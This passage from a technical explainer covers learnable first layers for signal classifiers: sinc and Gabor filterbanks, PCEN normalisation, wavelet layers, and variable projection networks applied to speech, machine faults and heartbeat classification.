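The constant f_min keeps the band away from 0 Hz and gives it a minimum width. The upper cutoff cannot exceed the Nyquist frequency. Ravanelli and Bengio did not enforce this upper limit because their filters stayed below it anyway.

A bank of F sinc filters, each L coefficients long, has 2F parameters, compared with F × L for an unconstrained convolution. SincNet used 80 filters of 251 coefficients, so its sinc layer has 160 parameters instead of 20,080. A designer can therefore lengthen the filters to sharpen their bands, which adds computation but no trainable parameters. The filters also have no learned gain, because later layers can scale their outputs.

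The construction has hardly changed since 2018. *DeepGESI* (2025), a model that predicts how well hearing-impaired listeners will understand speech, runs filters defined by the same formula alongside an ordinary spectrogram.

### A smooth band instead of a rectangle

A Gabor filter replaces the rectangle with a bell-shaped response. Zeghidour and colleagues write LEAF's version as

φ(t) = exp(i2πηt) · exp(−t² / 2σ²) / (√(2π) σ)

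The parameter η is the centre frequency, as a fraction of the sampling rate, and σ determines how long the filter lasts, in samples. The first factor is a wave, written as a complex number whose real part is a cosine and whose imaginary part is a sine. The rest is a bell curve that fades the wave out on both sides. The Fourier transform of the whole is another bell curve:

exp(−2π²σ²(f − η)²)

The Gabor filter's frequency response peaks at η, and its width at half height is about 0.375/σ. At 16,000 samples per second, a filter centred on 452 Hz and 60 Hz wide has η = 0.02825 and σ of about 100 samples, or 6 milliseconds. Halving the bandwidth to 30 Hz doubles σ to 200 samples. Every filter has some version of this trade-off between duration and bandwidth, because a short stretch of sound does not contain enough cycles to tell two close frequencies apart. No other filter shape has a smaller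 product of duration and bandwidth than the Gabor filter.

Gabor filters need no window as long as the bell curve fits inside the filter. Zeghidour and colleagues count the lack of a window as an advantage over sinc filters. With 401 coefficients and σ of 100, the curve falls to 14% of its peak at the ends, which is tolerable. With σ of 200 it falls only to 61%, so the filter cuts off much of the curve and its response ripples like that of an unwindowed sinc filter.

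The paper also loosely gives the bandwidth as 1/σ. The standard deviation of the bell in frequency is 1/(2πσ), about a sixth of that. The difference affects the paper's limits on σ, which run from 4√(2 log 2) to 2W√(2 log 2), where W is the filter length. These limits are meant to keep the width at half height between 1/W and half the sampling rate. By the exact formula, the smallest permitted σ gives a width of only 0.08 of the sampling rate, or about 1,270 Hz instead of 8,000 Hz. A designer who wants broader filters has to reduce the lower limit on σ. For a learned σ, the width at half height in hertz is 0.375/σ times the sampling rate.

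LEAF squares the real and imaginary parts of each filter's output and adds them. A single real filter's response to a steady tone oscillates with the tone. The real and imaginary parts come from a cosine and a sine filter, so one peaks when the other is zero, and the sum of their squares stays level because sin² + cos² = 1. This sum measures how much energy the band contains at each moment, and it barely changes if the sound shifts by a few samples. Each band needs two real filters instead of one, so forty bands need 80 filters of 401 coefficients each, or about 513 million multiplications per second of sound.

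The extra filters add no parameters, because the same η and σ generate both filters in a pair. An unconstrained layer that learned every coefficient of both filters would need 802 parameters per band. The unconstrained layer that Zeghidour and colleagues use for comparison in their 64-band experiments therefore has about 51,000 parameters.

A back end that treats the filter outputs as an image, with time on one axis and frequency on the other, relies on neighbouring rows holding neighbouring bands. The formula does not guarantee this order, because two centre frequencies can cross during training. In LEAF's experiments, filters that started in order usually stayed in order, and forcing them to did not change performance.

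### Smoothing and volume control

The filters produce one value per band for every sample, so one second of sound becomes 40 × 16,000 values. A mel filterbank produces only about 4,000. SincNet reduces the number by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each stretch. LEAF instead takes a weighted average over 401 samples, with weights that follow a bell curve, and moves on by 160 samples each time:

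p(t) = exp(−t² / 2σ²) / (√(2π) σ)

This Gaussian is a Gabor filter with a centre frequency of zero, which makes it a low-pass filter. Each band has its own σ, which adds one parameter per band. A wide bell smooths the output more, while a narrow one preserves quick changes. Zeghidour and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on speech recognition in which low-pass filtering consistently outperformed max-pooling.

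The last step replaces the logarithm of the mel filterbank. Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016), in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, had three complaints about the logarithm. It goes to minus infinity as the energy approaches zero, so engineers have to add an arbitrary constant. It spends much of its range on near-silence. And it gives different values for the same words spoken at different distances from the microphone. Their replacement, per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), works like an automatic volume control in each band. It first keeps a running average M of the band's energy E:

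M(t) = (1 − s) M(t − 1) + s E(t)

It then divides the current energy by that average and compresses the result:

PCEN(t) = (E(t) / (ε + M(t))^α + δ)^r − δ^r

The parameter s determines how quickly the average follows the sound. With s = 0.025 and one value every 10 milliseconds, the average mainly reflects the last 40 or so values, or about 0.4 seconds. The exponent α sets the strength of the volume control, from none at 0 to full at 1. The offset δ and the exponent r control the compression, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Wang and colleagues used α = 0.98, δ = 2 and r = 0.5.

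With these settings, a steady sound with an energy of 100 gives an output of 0.35. If the speaker moves closer and the energy settles at 10,000, the output rises only to 0.38, while the logarithm of the energy doubles. But when the energy jumps suddenly from 100 to 1,000, the output rises to 1.90 because the average has barely moved, then falls back to about 0.36 as the average catches up. PCEN therefore emphasises the beginnings of sounds, which suits speech.

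Per-channel energy normalization is less suited to detecting a hovering drone, whose whine is steady. A steady background with an energy of 1 gives an output of 0.32, and a steady whine with 100 times the energy gives almost the same output. Reducing α to 0.5 leaves the background at 0.32 but raises the whine to 2.05. Copying the speech settings to a task that depends on constant tones could therefore remove the signal that the filters were meant to find.

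Wang and colleagues tested PCEN on detecting the phrase "Ok Google" in noisy recordings made at a distance. On a difficult set of recordings from a car, at one false alarm per ten hours, PCEN with these fixed settings had a miss rate about 14 percentage points lower than the logarithm's, even though only the logarithm's network had trained on speech at many volumes. Learning α, δ and r separately for each band improved the results further. The researchers trained the logarithms of these parameters to keep the parameters positive.

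The researchers gave each band a slow and a fast running average and trained the mix between them, instead of training s directly. After training, even-numbered bands gave more weight to the slow average and odd-numbered bands to the fast one. Nothing about hearing explains this pattern. The researchers suspect that neighbouring bands carry much the same information, so the network alternated between slow and fast averages of it. Although s has a clear physical meaning, the length of a band's memory, its learned value seems to reflect how the network divides its work across bands.

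LEAF learns s for each band along with the other three PCEN parameters. Each band has seven learned parameters: two for the Gabor filter, one for smoothing and four for PCEN. A 64-band front end therefore has 448. The paper reports learned values of r between 1.9 and 2.6, although r normally lies between 0 and 1. It compares them with a cube root, so they are probably values of 1/r, which would put r between about 0.38 and 0.53.

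### Wavelets with a learned scale

A wavelet layer starts from a single curve ψ, the mother wavelet, and makes every filter by stretching it:

ψₛ(t) = ψ(t / s) / √s

Doubling the scale s makes the filter last twice as long, halves its centre frequency and halves its bandwidth. Convolving a signal with the stretched wavelet ψₛ measures how well the two match at every position, which gives the wavelet transform at that scale. Each filter needs only one learned number, s, which sets both its centre frequency and its bandwidth.

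Khan and Yener (2018), in *Learning filter widths of spectral decompositions with wavelets*, built what they call a wavelet deconvolution layer, although it performs convolution. Their mother wavelet is the Ricker wavelet, also called the Mexican hat, which has a central peak with a dip on either side. Up to a constant and a change of sign, the filter is

ψₛ(t) = (1 − t²/s²) · exp(−t² / 2s²)

The wavelet's response peaks at 0.225/s cycles per sample, where s is the scale in samples. At 16,000 samples per second, a scale of 8 gives a centre frequency of 450 Hz, and a scale of 16 gives 225 Hz. The band is very broad. At a scale of 8, the response stays above half its peak from about 217 to 737 Hz.

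The published formula leaves out the 2 in the exponent, and the published gradient has the same error. A wavelet's coefficients must add up to zero. Without the 2 they don't, so the filter passes a constant signal at 82% of its peak response, which makes it close to a low-pass filter.

To learn the scale s, the layer computes the derivative of the network's error with respect to each filter coefficient, as in any convolution. It multiplies each one by the derivative of that coefficient with respect to s, then adds up the products. The sum shows whether stretching or squeezing the wavelet would reduce the error. The filter's length can change with the scale. Khan and Yener suggest a length of ten times s, up to the length of the signal, so that the curve always fits.

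The first experiment tested whether the layer could find known frequencies. Each artificial signal contained three frequencies one after another, in rising order for one class and falling order for the other. The two classes have the same Fourier transform, so a network must use the timing of the frequencies to tell them apart. The layer's scales converged on these frequencies from several random starting points, and the network separated the classes almost perfectly.

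On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences, the network with the wavelet layer had an error rate of 18.1% in recognising individual speech sounds. An earlier convolutional network with nearly the same design had an error rate of 18.9% with mel features, and a more elaborate one had 16.5%. The 0.8-point gain is weak evidence that the learned scales were better, because the wavelet version also used a different training algorithm and the test had only 192 sentences. The result does show that one learned number per filter can match features that took decades to refine. On a third set of signals, for which nobody had designed good features, the wavelet network's error rate was 42.5%, compared with 44.9% for the best competing method.

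Stock and Anderson (2022), in *Trainable Wavelet Neural Network for Non-Stationary Signals*, used the complex Morlet wavelet instead. Apart from a constant, it is

ψ(t) = exp(i2πft) · exp(−t² / 2sₜ²), with sₜ = w / (2πf)

This is the Gabor filter, parameterized differently. LEAF learns the centre frequency and the duration independently. Here the duration depends on the frequency f and a number w, which determines how many cycles fit under the bell curve. If training adjusts both f and w, the layer can form the same filters as LEAF, within the limits the designer sets. If w stays fixed, as it did at 10 in both of Stock and Anderson's experiments, the layer learns only f for each filter, and filters with a higher f are shorter and cover a wider band. After each training step, the program clips f to between 0.5 and 30 Hz.

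Their first experiment used artificial signals lasting 0.8 seconds, each with a constant 9 Hz background wave and a brief burst at either 5 or 15 Hz. Two filters began at 8 and 12 Hz. After 60 passes through the 240 training signals, one filter had reached 5 Hz and the network was right 98% of the time. The other filter approached 15 Hz only after 480 passes, when accuracy on the 60 test signals reached 100%. One correct filter was nearly enough because a signal without a 5 Hz burst had to contain a 15 Hz one. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that every filter has found a useful frequency.

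In the second, harder experiment, the network had to distinguish atmospheric gravity waves, ripples in the air that show up in clouds, from ordinary clouds in satellite images. Each 128-pixel row or column of an image patch served as a signal. Twenty learned Morlet filters gave an average accuracy of 81.74% over ten runs, with a spread of 3.03 points. A fixed bank of 20 Morlet filters gave 80.57%, with a spread of 1.12. The difference is well within the learned filters' spread, so learning the frequencies did little for accuracy here, and it made the results less stable.

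The learned frequencies are also hard to interpret physically. The images came from animations with different zoom levels and no common map projection, so a wave of the same length in kilometres can have a different frequency in each. A filter at 13.2 "Hz" corresponds to a definite number of cycles per line of pixels, but it would correspond to a definite distance in the atmosphere only if the images had a consistent physical scale.

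A damaged bearing or gear tooth strikes something as it turns, and each blow makes the machine ring briefly. In *WaveletKernelNet*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tried three mother wavelets on such vibrations: the Ricker, the Morlet and the Laplace, which starts abruptly and then dies away. Training adjusted each filter's scale and its translation, or position in time. The translation probably matters little, because convolution already slides the filter to every position, so changing it mainly shifts that filter's output in time relative to the others.

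For the main test, the researchers recorded an undamaged bearing and bearings with six kinds of damage at 96,000 samples per second. They cut the recordings into pieces of 1,000 samples and used about 52,000 pieces for training and 13,000 for testing. The networks differed only in the first layer, and each accuracy is the average of 20 results.

| First layer | Accuracy on bearings | Accuracy on helical gears |
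|---|---|---|
| Laplace wavelet | 99.91% | 97.59% |
| Morlet wavelet | 92.85% | 95.15% |
| Ricker wavelet | 92.61% | 94.72% |
| Unconstrained convolution | 89.59% | 83.45% |
| Sine function | 86.72% | 77.21% |

Li and colleagues attribute the order to how well each shape matches the blows. The Laplace wavelet resembles the ringing of a struck object, while a sine wave suits signals that continue unchanged. The Laplace wavelet's large lead over the other two supports this explanation, because all three layers have the same number of parameters. A third test, on gears from an aircraft engine, fits the explanation less well. At the lowest speed, the sine layer scored 86.41%, compared with 80.58% for the unconstrained convolution.

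Two features of the experiment limit what a builder can take from it. The researchers divided the pieces at random, so training and test pieces came from the same recordings of the same bearings, and the network may do worse on a bearing in another machine. The filters were also only 16 samples (a sixth of a millisecond) long, too short to hold a full cycle of any frequency below 6,000 Hz. At larger scales the program cuts off most of the wavelet, so the learned scale no longer describes the filter the network uses.

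The wavelet layer had 200 parameters for 100 filters, compared with 1,700 for the unconstrained layer, which also had one bias per filter. Constrained Morlet layers are still used in work on machine faults. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) uses one as its first layer and takes the absolute value of the output to bring out the impacts.

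### Choosing a form

The layers differ mainly in which properties of a filter training can change separately.

| Layer | Learned for each filter | Example | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SincNet | lower and upper cutoff | 80 filters | 160 |
| LEAF, filters only | centre frequency and duration | 40 filters | 80 |
| LEAF, complete | the same, plus smoothing and four PCEN values | 64 bands | 448 |
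| Wavelet deconvolution | scale | 7 filters | 7 |
| Morlet layer with w fixed | frequency | 20 filters | 20 |
| WaveletKernelNet | scale and translation | 100 filters | 200 |

Sinc filters work well when the useful information lies between two definite frequencies and strong interference, such as a motor's hum, lies just outside them. They also describe wide bands well because their response is nearly flat from one edge to the other, though this means they cannot weight one part of the band more than another. Steep edges require a long filter with many coefficients, which blurs the timing of short events.

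A Gabor filter is the better choice when the timing of a sound matters as much as its frequency. Its frequency response has no steep edges, so a strong tone just outside the nominal band still gets through at reduced strength. It also cannot pass a wide range of frequencies equally, because its response falls off on both sides of the centre.

A wavelet with a learned scale suits signals with long low-frequency components and brief high-frequency ones. But changing the scale alone cannot produce a narrow filter at a high frequency. If a detector has to separate a drone's whine at 4,000 Hz from another tone 100 Hz away, a Morlet filter with w fixed at 10 is about 940 Hz wide at that frequency and passes both tones. A Gabor filter can narrow its band to 60 Hz without moving its centre. The wavelet's advantage is that tying bandwidth to frequency removes a parameter that training could get wrong,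 which may help when there are few examples.

The direct evidence comparing sinc and Gabor filters is mixed. In *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet*, Maciejko (2026) replaced sinc filters with Gabor filters in two networks that detect faked speech. The error rate fell from 4.131% to 4.025% in one network and rose from 1.778% to 2.000% in the other. Adding LEAF's smoothing reduced the first network's error further, to 3.807%, but raised the second's to 2.406%. The paper lists 70 filters for the Gabor banks and 20 and 32 for the sinc banks, so the filter shape may not have been the only change. The differences are small and in opposite directions, so they give little reason to prefer either shape for this task.

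The processing after the filters may matter more than the filters' shape. When Zeghidour and colleagues gave SincNet the pooling and normalisation (PCEN) from LEAF, it closed most of its gap with LEAF on a large test of labelling everyday sounds. A builder who compares filter shapes should therefore keep the pooling and normalisation the same, or improvements from those stages will be wrongly attributed to the shape.

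The symmetric filters here, including the sinc, Gabor, Morlet and Ricker forms, have envelopes that rise and fall at the same rate, so they cannot match a sudden blow followed by a slow decay as closely as the Laplace wavelet does. The Laplace wavelet starts abruptly, so it is a poor match for a sound that swells gradually. Later layers can combine several filters to detect patterns that a single filter matches poorly, but the combination no longer has a label in hertz or milliseconds.

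The designer therefore has to know something about the signal before choosing a formula. Ámon and colleagues analyse an artificial signal, whose frequency changes over time, with two mother wavelets, and one shows the changes much more clearly than the other. They conclude that the wavelet's shape should be adjustable too, and their rational Gaussian wavelets add parameters for it. They also object to the number of values that convolution produces, one for every filter at every position, which the network then has to condense by pooling. If the important events occur at predictable places, as in a single heartbeat, a layer can learn a few positions as well as a few scales and compute one value for each.

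## Building a layer that fits a signal with a few adjustable curves

Software can cut a heart trace into single beats, each with its main peak at the same place in the window. A layer can then hold a few curves in place, calculate how much of each curve it takes to rebuild the beat, and use those amounts as features. Variable projection can do this calculation inside a network while training adjusts the curves.

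### A least-squares fit as a layer

Suppose that a signal x has N samples and that the layer uses m curves, each also N samples long. The curves form the columns of a matrix Φ(θ), where θ holds the few parameters that set their positions and shapes. The layer approximates the signal as a weighted sum of the curves:

x ≈ Φ(θ)c = c₁φ₁(θ) + … + cₘφₘ(θ)

For any given θ, least squares finds the coefficients c that make the sum of squared errors, ‖x − Φ(θ)c‖², as small as possible. The solution is

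c = Φ⁺(θ)x, with Φ⁺ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ

Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ, and this formula for it holds as long as no curve is a weighted sum of the others. Training only has to find θ, which is the same for every signal. The layer calculates a new c for each signal.

For example, a layer with the two curves (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) can rebuild the signal (2, 3, 1) exactly as twice the first curve plus the second, so least squares gives the coefficients 2 and 1. The weighted sums used in convolution would give 5 and 4, because each sum includes the whole middle sample, while least squares divides that sample between the curves.

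Because of this division, when curves overlap, a coefficient can depend on samples where its own curve is zero. Here c₁ = (2x₁ + x₂ − x₃)/3, which depends on the third sample even though the first curve is zero there. Plotting the matching row of Φ⁺, instead of the curve, shows which samples a coefficient depends on.

Kovács and colleagues write that the layer can pass on either the fitted signal Φc or only the m coefficients. The fitted signal has N samples and leaves out whatever the curves cannot represent. They expect this filtering to suit regression, where the network predicts a quantity. Passing on only the coefficients suits classification. Their heartbeat detector and the later wavelet version both pass on the coefficients.

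Φ⁺ is fixed once training ends, so the layer multiplies every signal by the same table of numbers. With ten curves and 300 samples, this takes 3,000 multiplications. A fully connected layer with 3,000 weights performs the same operation, but here a handful of parameters generate all the weights. Like a fully connected layer, this one does not adjust for shifts in timing, so if a beat sits 20 samples late in its window, the curves stay in place and the coefficients change.

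The name may cause confusion because researchers also use variable projection to train ordinary networks. There, c is usually the last layer's weights, which are the same for all examples. *Boost Like a (Var)Pro* (2026) traces the name to this kind of search, which varies only θ and pairs each value with its best c.

### Training the curves

Training needs to know how the coefficients react when a curve moves. The mathematicians Gene Golub and Victor Pereyra published the derivative of the pseudoinverse in 1973, and Kovács and colleagues built it into backpropagation. If the curves are independent, a small change ∂Φ in them changes the coefficients by

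∂c = −Φ⁺(∂Φ)c + (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹(∂Φ)ᵀ(x − Φc)

The term with the minus sign compensates for the change in the curves. For example, a curve that becomes 1% taller needs a coefficient about 1% smaller. The other term depends on x − Φc, the part of the signal left over after the fit. If a moving curve starts to overlap that remainder, its coefficient grows.

The fit also gives training a second objective. Kovács and colleagues add a penalty to the classification error:

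penalty = α × average of ‖x − Φc‖² / ‖x‖²

The fraction is the share of a signal's energy that the curves miss. If the curves capture 90% of the energy and α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.01. Earlier work had found that accurate fits tend to give good features, and the researchers expected a good classifier to pick up the main characteristics of its signals anyway. In their simulations, the penalty could speed up training and made some configurations converge that otherwise diverged.

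The penalty also helps keep the layer readable. Without it, training could put a curve wherever it helps separate the classes, even if no signal contains such a wave. But the penalty works much better for large waves than for small ones. A wave a tenth as tall as the main one and twice as long has only a fiftieth of its energy, so leaving it out barely worsens the fit.

Curves that become too similar also cause a problem, since small changes in the signal can produce large changes in their coefficients. Suppose two curves are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), and the signal is (1, 0.1). The coefficients are −9 and 10. If the signal's second sample rises to 0.11, they become −10 and 11. The fit is perfect both times, but the coefficients are useless as descriptions of the signal. Kovács and colleagues solve the least-squares problem with a singular value decomposition, the most stable standard method,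 but this cannot make similar curves distinguishable. A builder should monitor the condition number of Φ, which rises as the curves become more alike.

### Hermite curves with one shift and one stretch

VPNet, the network that Kovács and colleagues built, avoids overlap by using Hermite functions:

hₖ(t) = Hₖ(t) · exp(−t²/2) / √(√π · 2ᵏ · k!)

The polynomials Hₖ start with H₀ = 1, H₁ = 2t and H₂ = 4t² − 2, and each later one follows from the two before it. The function h₀ is a plain bell curve, h₁ is a trough followed by a peak, and h₂ has a dip between two peaks. Each further function has one more swing. VPNet moves and squeezes the whole family together:

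φₖ(t) = √λ · hₖ(λ(t − τ))

The parameter τ is the position of the centre, and a larger λ makes all the curves narrower. The layer learns only τ and λ, however many functions it uses.

Hermite functions are orthogonal, so the product of any two different ones sums to zero. With suitable sampling, Φ⁺ therefore equals Φᵀ, and each coefficient depends only on its own curve. This holds only if the curves fit inside the window, so Kovács and colleagues recommend keeping both τ − 3/λ and τ + 3/λ within it. For curves centered in a window of 100 samples, this means λ must be at least 0.06. Outside these limits, the window cuts off the curves' tails, and in the worst case the curves become linearly dependent.

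The coefficients are also interpretable. A large coefficient for h₀ indicates a symmetric, bell-like wave, and a large one for h₁ indicates a lopsided wave.

The first test used artificial signals in three classes. Each signal was a weighted sum of five Hermite functions whose position and width varied slightly at random. Three of the coefficients determined the class, and the other two were distractors. Training used 5,000 signals per class, and testing used another 5,000. Kovács and colleagues tried more than 8,000 configurations of VPNet, convolutional networks and fully connected networks. The table gives the best test accuracy at several network sizes, measured by total parameter count.

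| Parameters | VPNet | Convolutional | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 99.41% | – | – |
| 60–69 | 99.64% | 71.65% | – |
| 100–119 | 99.97% | 98.86% | – |
| 120–139 | 99.98% | 99.41% | 81.14% |
| 160–179 | 99.96% | 99.92% | 97.01% |
| 480 or more | – | – | 99.91% |

VPNet needed about a third as many parameters as the convolutional network to reach 99.41%. This is close to a best case, because the same formula generated both the signals and the layer's curves. Choosing the best of many configurations by test accuracy also inflates the results of all three networks. Even in the smallest networks, most of the parameters are in the back end. With seven features, four hidden units and three outputs, VPNet has 49 parameters, and only two of them are in the Hermite layer.

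The second test used real heartbeats from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a public collection of 48 recordings. The task was to separate normal beats from ventricular ectopic beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Kovács and colleagues used an established split that puts different patients in the training and test sets. They cut out 100 samples, or about 0.28 seconds, around each main peak, using the peak positions marked in the database. A hospital monitor would have to detect the peaks itself, and any error would shift the beat relative to the curves.

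A balanced version of the data had 8,520 beats for training and 6,440 for testing, half of them ectopic. The full version had around 50,000 beats in each set, most of them normal.

| Network | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, full | Ectopic beats found, full | Correct alarms, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPNet | 96.65% | 98.45% | 83.07% | 93.37% |
| Convolutional | 96.34% | 98.35% | 84.07% | 90.93% |
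| Fully connected | 94.38% | 97.49% | 83.70% | 80.21% |

"Correct alarms" is the share of beats flagged as ectopic that were in fact ectopic. On the balanced data, VPNet's lead over the convolutional network is about 20 beats. On the full data, VPNet found slightly fewer ectopic beats than either rival but raised fewer false alarms, and a hospital might prefer either balance. The researchers limited the first layers of the main rivals to about as many outputs as VPNet had features, so the comparison mainly concerns very small networks. It shows that two parameters can replace a learned first layer at that size with little or no loss.

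### Wavelets with an adjustable shape

Hermite functions suit a single compact wave, but a whole heartbeat has several waves at different times. Ámon, Fenech and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous wavelet transform based variable projection networks*, gave each curve its own scale and position instead. The rational Gaussian wavelet layer of 2025 also lets training change the shape of the mother wavelet:

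ψ(t) = C · P(t) · v(t) · exp(−t²/2)

P(t) = t · (t² − t₁²) · … · (t² − tₚ²)

v(t) = 1 / (r₁(t) · … · rₙ(t)), with rₖ(t) = ((t − aₖ)² + bₖ²) · ((t + aₖ)² + bₖ²)

The constant C gives the wavelet unit energy. The wavelet crosses the axis at the zeros t₁ to tₚ, at their mirror images and at t = 0. Each pole is a complex number with real part aₖ and imaginary part bₖ. When t is near aₖ and bₖ is small, rₖ is also small, and dividing by it makes a spike. With aₖ = 1 and bₖ = 0.1, dividing by rₖ makes v about 25 times as large at t = 1 as at t = 0. With bₖ = 1, the spike disappears. The poles therefore set where the sharp features are and how sharp they are, and the bell curve makes the whole shape fade out on both sides.

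The layer makes each of its m curves by stretching the mother wavelet by a scale s and moving it to a position τ:

φ(t) = ψ((t − τ)/s) / √s

Each curve has two parameters of its own, and all the curves share the same zeros and poles. A zero adds one parameter and a pole adds two, because a pole has two parts, so a layer with m curves, p zeros and n poles has 2m + p + 2n parameters. Ámon and colleagues used eight curves, ten zeros and three poles, or 16 + 10 + 6 = 32 parameters, to show that eight coefficients can rebuild a heart trace. If the parameters are fitted to just one trace, a program has to store them along with the coefficients, which makes 40 numbers instead of eight. Their heartbeat classifier has ten curves, three zeros and four poles, or 20 + 3 + 8 = 31 parameters.

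Ámon and colleagues prove that every wavelet of this form is admissible, meaning that its coefficients at all scales and positions are enough to reconstruct the signal. Admissibility requires the wavelet's positive and negative areas to cancel, which they always do here because the left half is an upside-down mirror image of the right half. The proof also requires bₖ to be nonzero, since the wavelet would otherwise become infinite at aₖ. In code, replacing bₖ with bₖ² plus a small constant prevents this. Admissibility does not guarantee that a layer with only ten coefficients can reconstruct the signal, because ten coefficients cannot determine 300 arbitrary samples.

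The paper calls the layer's outputs approximate wavelet coefficients and concludes from an error bound that they tend to the true coefficients as the sampling rate rises. The bound does not support this conclusion, because one of its terms levels off at a nonzero value. This happens because finer sampling does not remove the effect of overlapping curves. In the three-sample example, repeating every sample to imitate a finer recording still gives 2 and 1 by least squares, while the wavelet-style totals remain 5 and 4 after allowing for the extra samples. The outputs are still the best fit, but a reader should not treat each one as a separate measurement of how well its wavelet matches the signal.

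The preprint's derivatives also need correcting. The formula for a pole multiplies by the other r factors instead of dividing by them, and the formula for a zero leaves out the leading t. Automatic differentiation, which standard machine-learning software provides, avoids both mistakes.

### The heartbeat test

Ámon and colleagues used the same database, task and type of split as Kovács and colleagues, with about 50,000 beats in each set. They used 300 samples per beat instead of 100, to include the smaller waves before and after the main one. They compared three first layers, each with ten coefficients and followed by the same 15 hidden units and one output. The Ricker layer learned ten scales and ten positions for a wavelet of fixed shape.

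| First layer | Parameters in layer | Accuracy | Ectopic beats found | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Gaussian | 31 | 98.51% | 85.48% | 94.71% |
| Hermite | 2 | 97.42% | 82.75% | 83.63% |
| Ricker | 20 | 95.69% | 51.68% | 87.27% |

These figures imply that about 7.7% of the test beats were ectopic, so a program that called every beat normal would be right 92.3% of the time. In 1,000 beats, about 77 would be ectopic. The rational Gaussian network would find 66 of them and raise about four false alarms. The Hermite network would find 64 and raise about 12 false alarms. The Ricker network would find only 40, although its accuracy looks respectable. Both heartbeat papers swap the usual names "precision" and "recall" in their definitions, but the formulas show which measure is meant.

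Ámon and colleagues included the Ricker layer to measure the effect of a learnable shape. The gap is large, but the learnable shape may not fully explain it. Ten wavelets with free scales and positions should be able to fit a heartbeat reasonably well, so the Ricker network may have trained badly. The paper reports only one result per network, so readers can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

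The advantage over Hermite functions is also less certain than it looks in the table. On its own 100-sample window, VPNet reached 98.45% with a two-parameter layer, 0.06 points below the rational Gaussian wavelet network. The test sets were not identical, since about 6.8% of VPNet's test beats were ectopic, judging from the published figures. The wavelet network's detection rate for ectopic beats was about 2.4 percentage points higher. But a builder who can cut the window tightly around one wave should probably try the two-parameter layer before adding 29 more parameters.

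An ordinary fully connected layer would need 3,010 parameters, including one bias per feature, to turn 300 samples into ten features, compared with 31 here. Ámon and colleagues argue that some rival methods are much more complex, but they do not list those methods' parameter counts. They also describe their accuracy as level with the best published methods. Their method found 85.48% of ectopic beats, which is nearer the middle than the top of the 77–96% range in a survey they cite. The survey's range for correct alarms is 63–99%. Kovács and colleagues caution that most of the surveyed methods sorted beats into three or five classes, which prevents a direct comparison.

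### What the parameters reveal about a heartbeat

In a healthy trace, a small hump called the P wave comes before the tall, narrow QRS complex, which contains the main peak. According to the medical literature that Ámon and colleagues cite, cardiologists recognise a ventricular ectopic beat by a wide, oddly shaped QRS complex and a missing P wave. The researchers plotted the trained wavelets to see whether they matched this description. One wavelet lay at the P wave, and its coefficient was relatively large in a healthy beat and small in an ectopic one. A wide wavelet lay at the QRS complex and had a larger coefficient in the ectopic beat. Two others corresponded to a healthy QRS complex.

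This match is encouraging, and an unconstrained layer would have no positions and scales to compare. However, the comparison of coefficients shows only one beat of each kind, and the text gives a medical role to only four of the ten wavelets. VPNet's window contains at most part of the P wave, yet its accuracy was almost the same, so the P wave may add little to the decision even if one wavelet does measure it. Plotting that wavelet's coefficient for all 50,000 test beats would be a simple next step before any formal test of the interpretation.

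The position τ marks the wavelet's centre, where the curve crosses zero, rather than its highest point. If a symmetric hump is centred at τ, the wavelet's two halves cancel and the overlap is zero. A wavelet that measures a P wave therefore normally has its centre to one side of the wave. Ámon and colleagues account for this by plotting each coefficient at its wavelet's highest point.

Interpreting the scale s also requires the rest of the formula, because separately trained layers can have different mother wavelets, so the same s may give different durations. A builder can instead report the duration directly, for example as the length of the interval that contains 95% of the wavelet's energy.

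The zeros and poles account for 11 of the 31 parameters, and Ámon and colleagues give none of them a medical meaning. Each zero tₖ gives the exact points where the wavelet crosses the axis, τ ± s·tₖ, but a pole's effect depends on the other factors. A pole with aₖ = 0 and bₖ = 10 hardly changes the shape, and bₖ = 12 would give nearly the same wavelet, so the learned value may carry no information. Two zeros beside a sharp pole can cancel nearly all its effect. Very different lists of zeros and poles can therefore produce almost the same curve. It makes more sense to plot the mother wavelet and interpret its shape than to interpret the 11 numbers separately.

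The back end's hidden units can represent combinations such as "a wide QRS complex or a missing P wave", which a single weighted sum cannot fully capture. Nobody has reported how accurate this detector would be without the hidden units. All three networks in the comparison used the same back end, so the experiment measured only the effect of the feature layer. Kovács and colleagues observe that interpretability tends to fall as more hidden layers follow the fit, because training optimizes for separating the classes. They suggest a larger reconstruction penalty as a partial remedy.

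Each unit in the first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the ten coefficients. Because the fit is linear, this is equivalent to a weighted sum of the 300 samples, with weights that form a fixed curve. A builder can multiply the layer's weights by Φ⁺ to get these 15 curves, which are easier to interpret than the weights alone, and plot them over a heartbeat. The curves show what each unit responds to, but not how the output combines the units.

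### Tires, brakes and drones

Most of the later applications involve wheels, which, like hearts, produce repeating signals. Dózsa, Radó and colleagues (2021) put a force sensor in a tire, split its output into single revolutions and described them with Hermite functions to detect abnormal road surfaces. The journal version of the wavelet paper (Ámon, Fenech and colleagues, 2025) added a test on tire signals to the medical ones. *Detection of brake disc deformation with adaptive wavelet neural networks* (Dózsa, Őri and colleagues, 2026) used vibration and brake-fluid pressure to find deformed discs, and reported better detection than earlier methods. The approach therefore works on signals other than heartbeats, though overlapping groups of researchers carried out all of these studies.

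*Second-order optimization of variable projection SVM models and road abnormality detection* (Angino, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) kept the Hermite layer but replaced the neural back end with a support vector machine. The data were 517 tire revolutions recorded on public roads in Budapest. The layer produced five coefficients for each signal, and the support vector machine compared them with those of the training signals to decide whether the road had a pothole or bump. The average accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 97% for earlier networks that used 11 Hermite functions, so the feature layer does not depend on a neural back end. The support vector machine is not especially small, however, because it has one weight per training signal, or about 414 in each test, in addition to the layer's two parameters.

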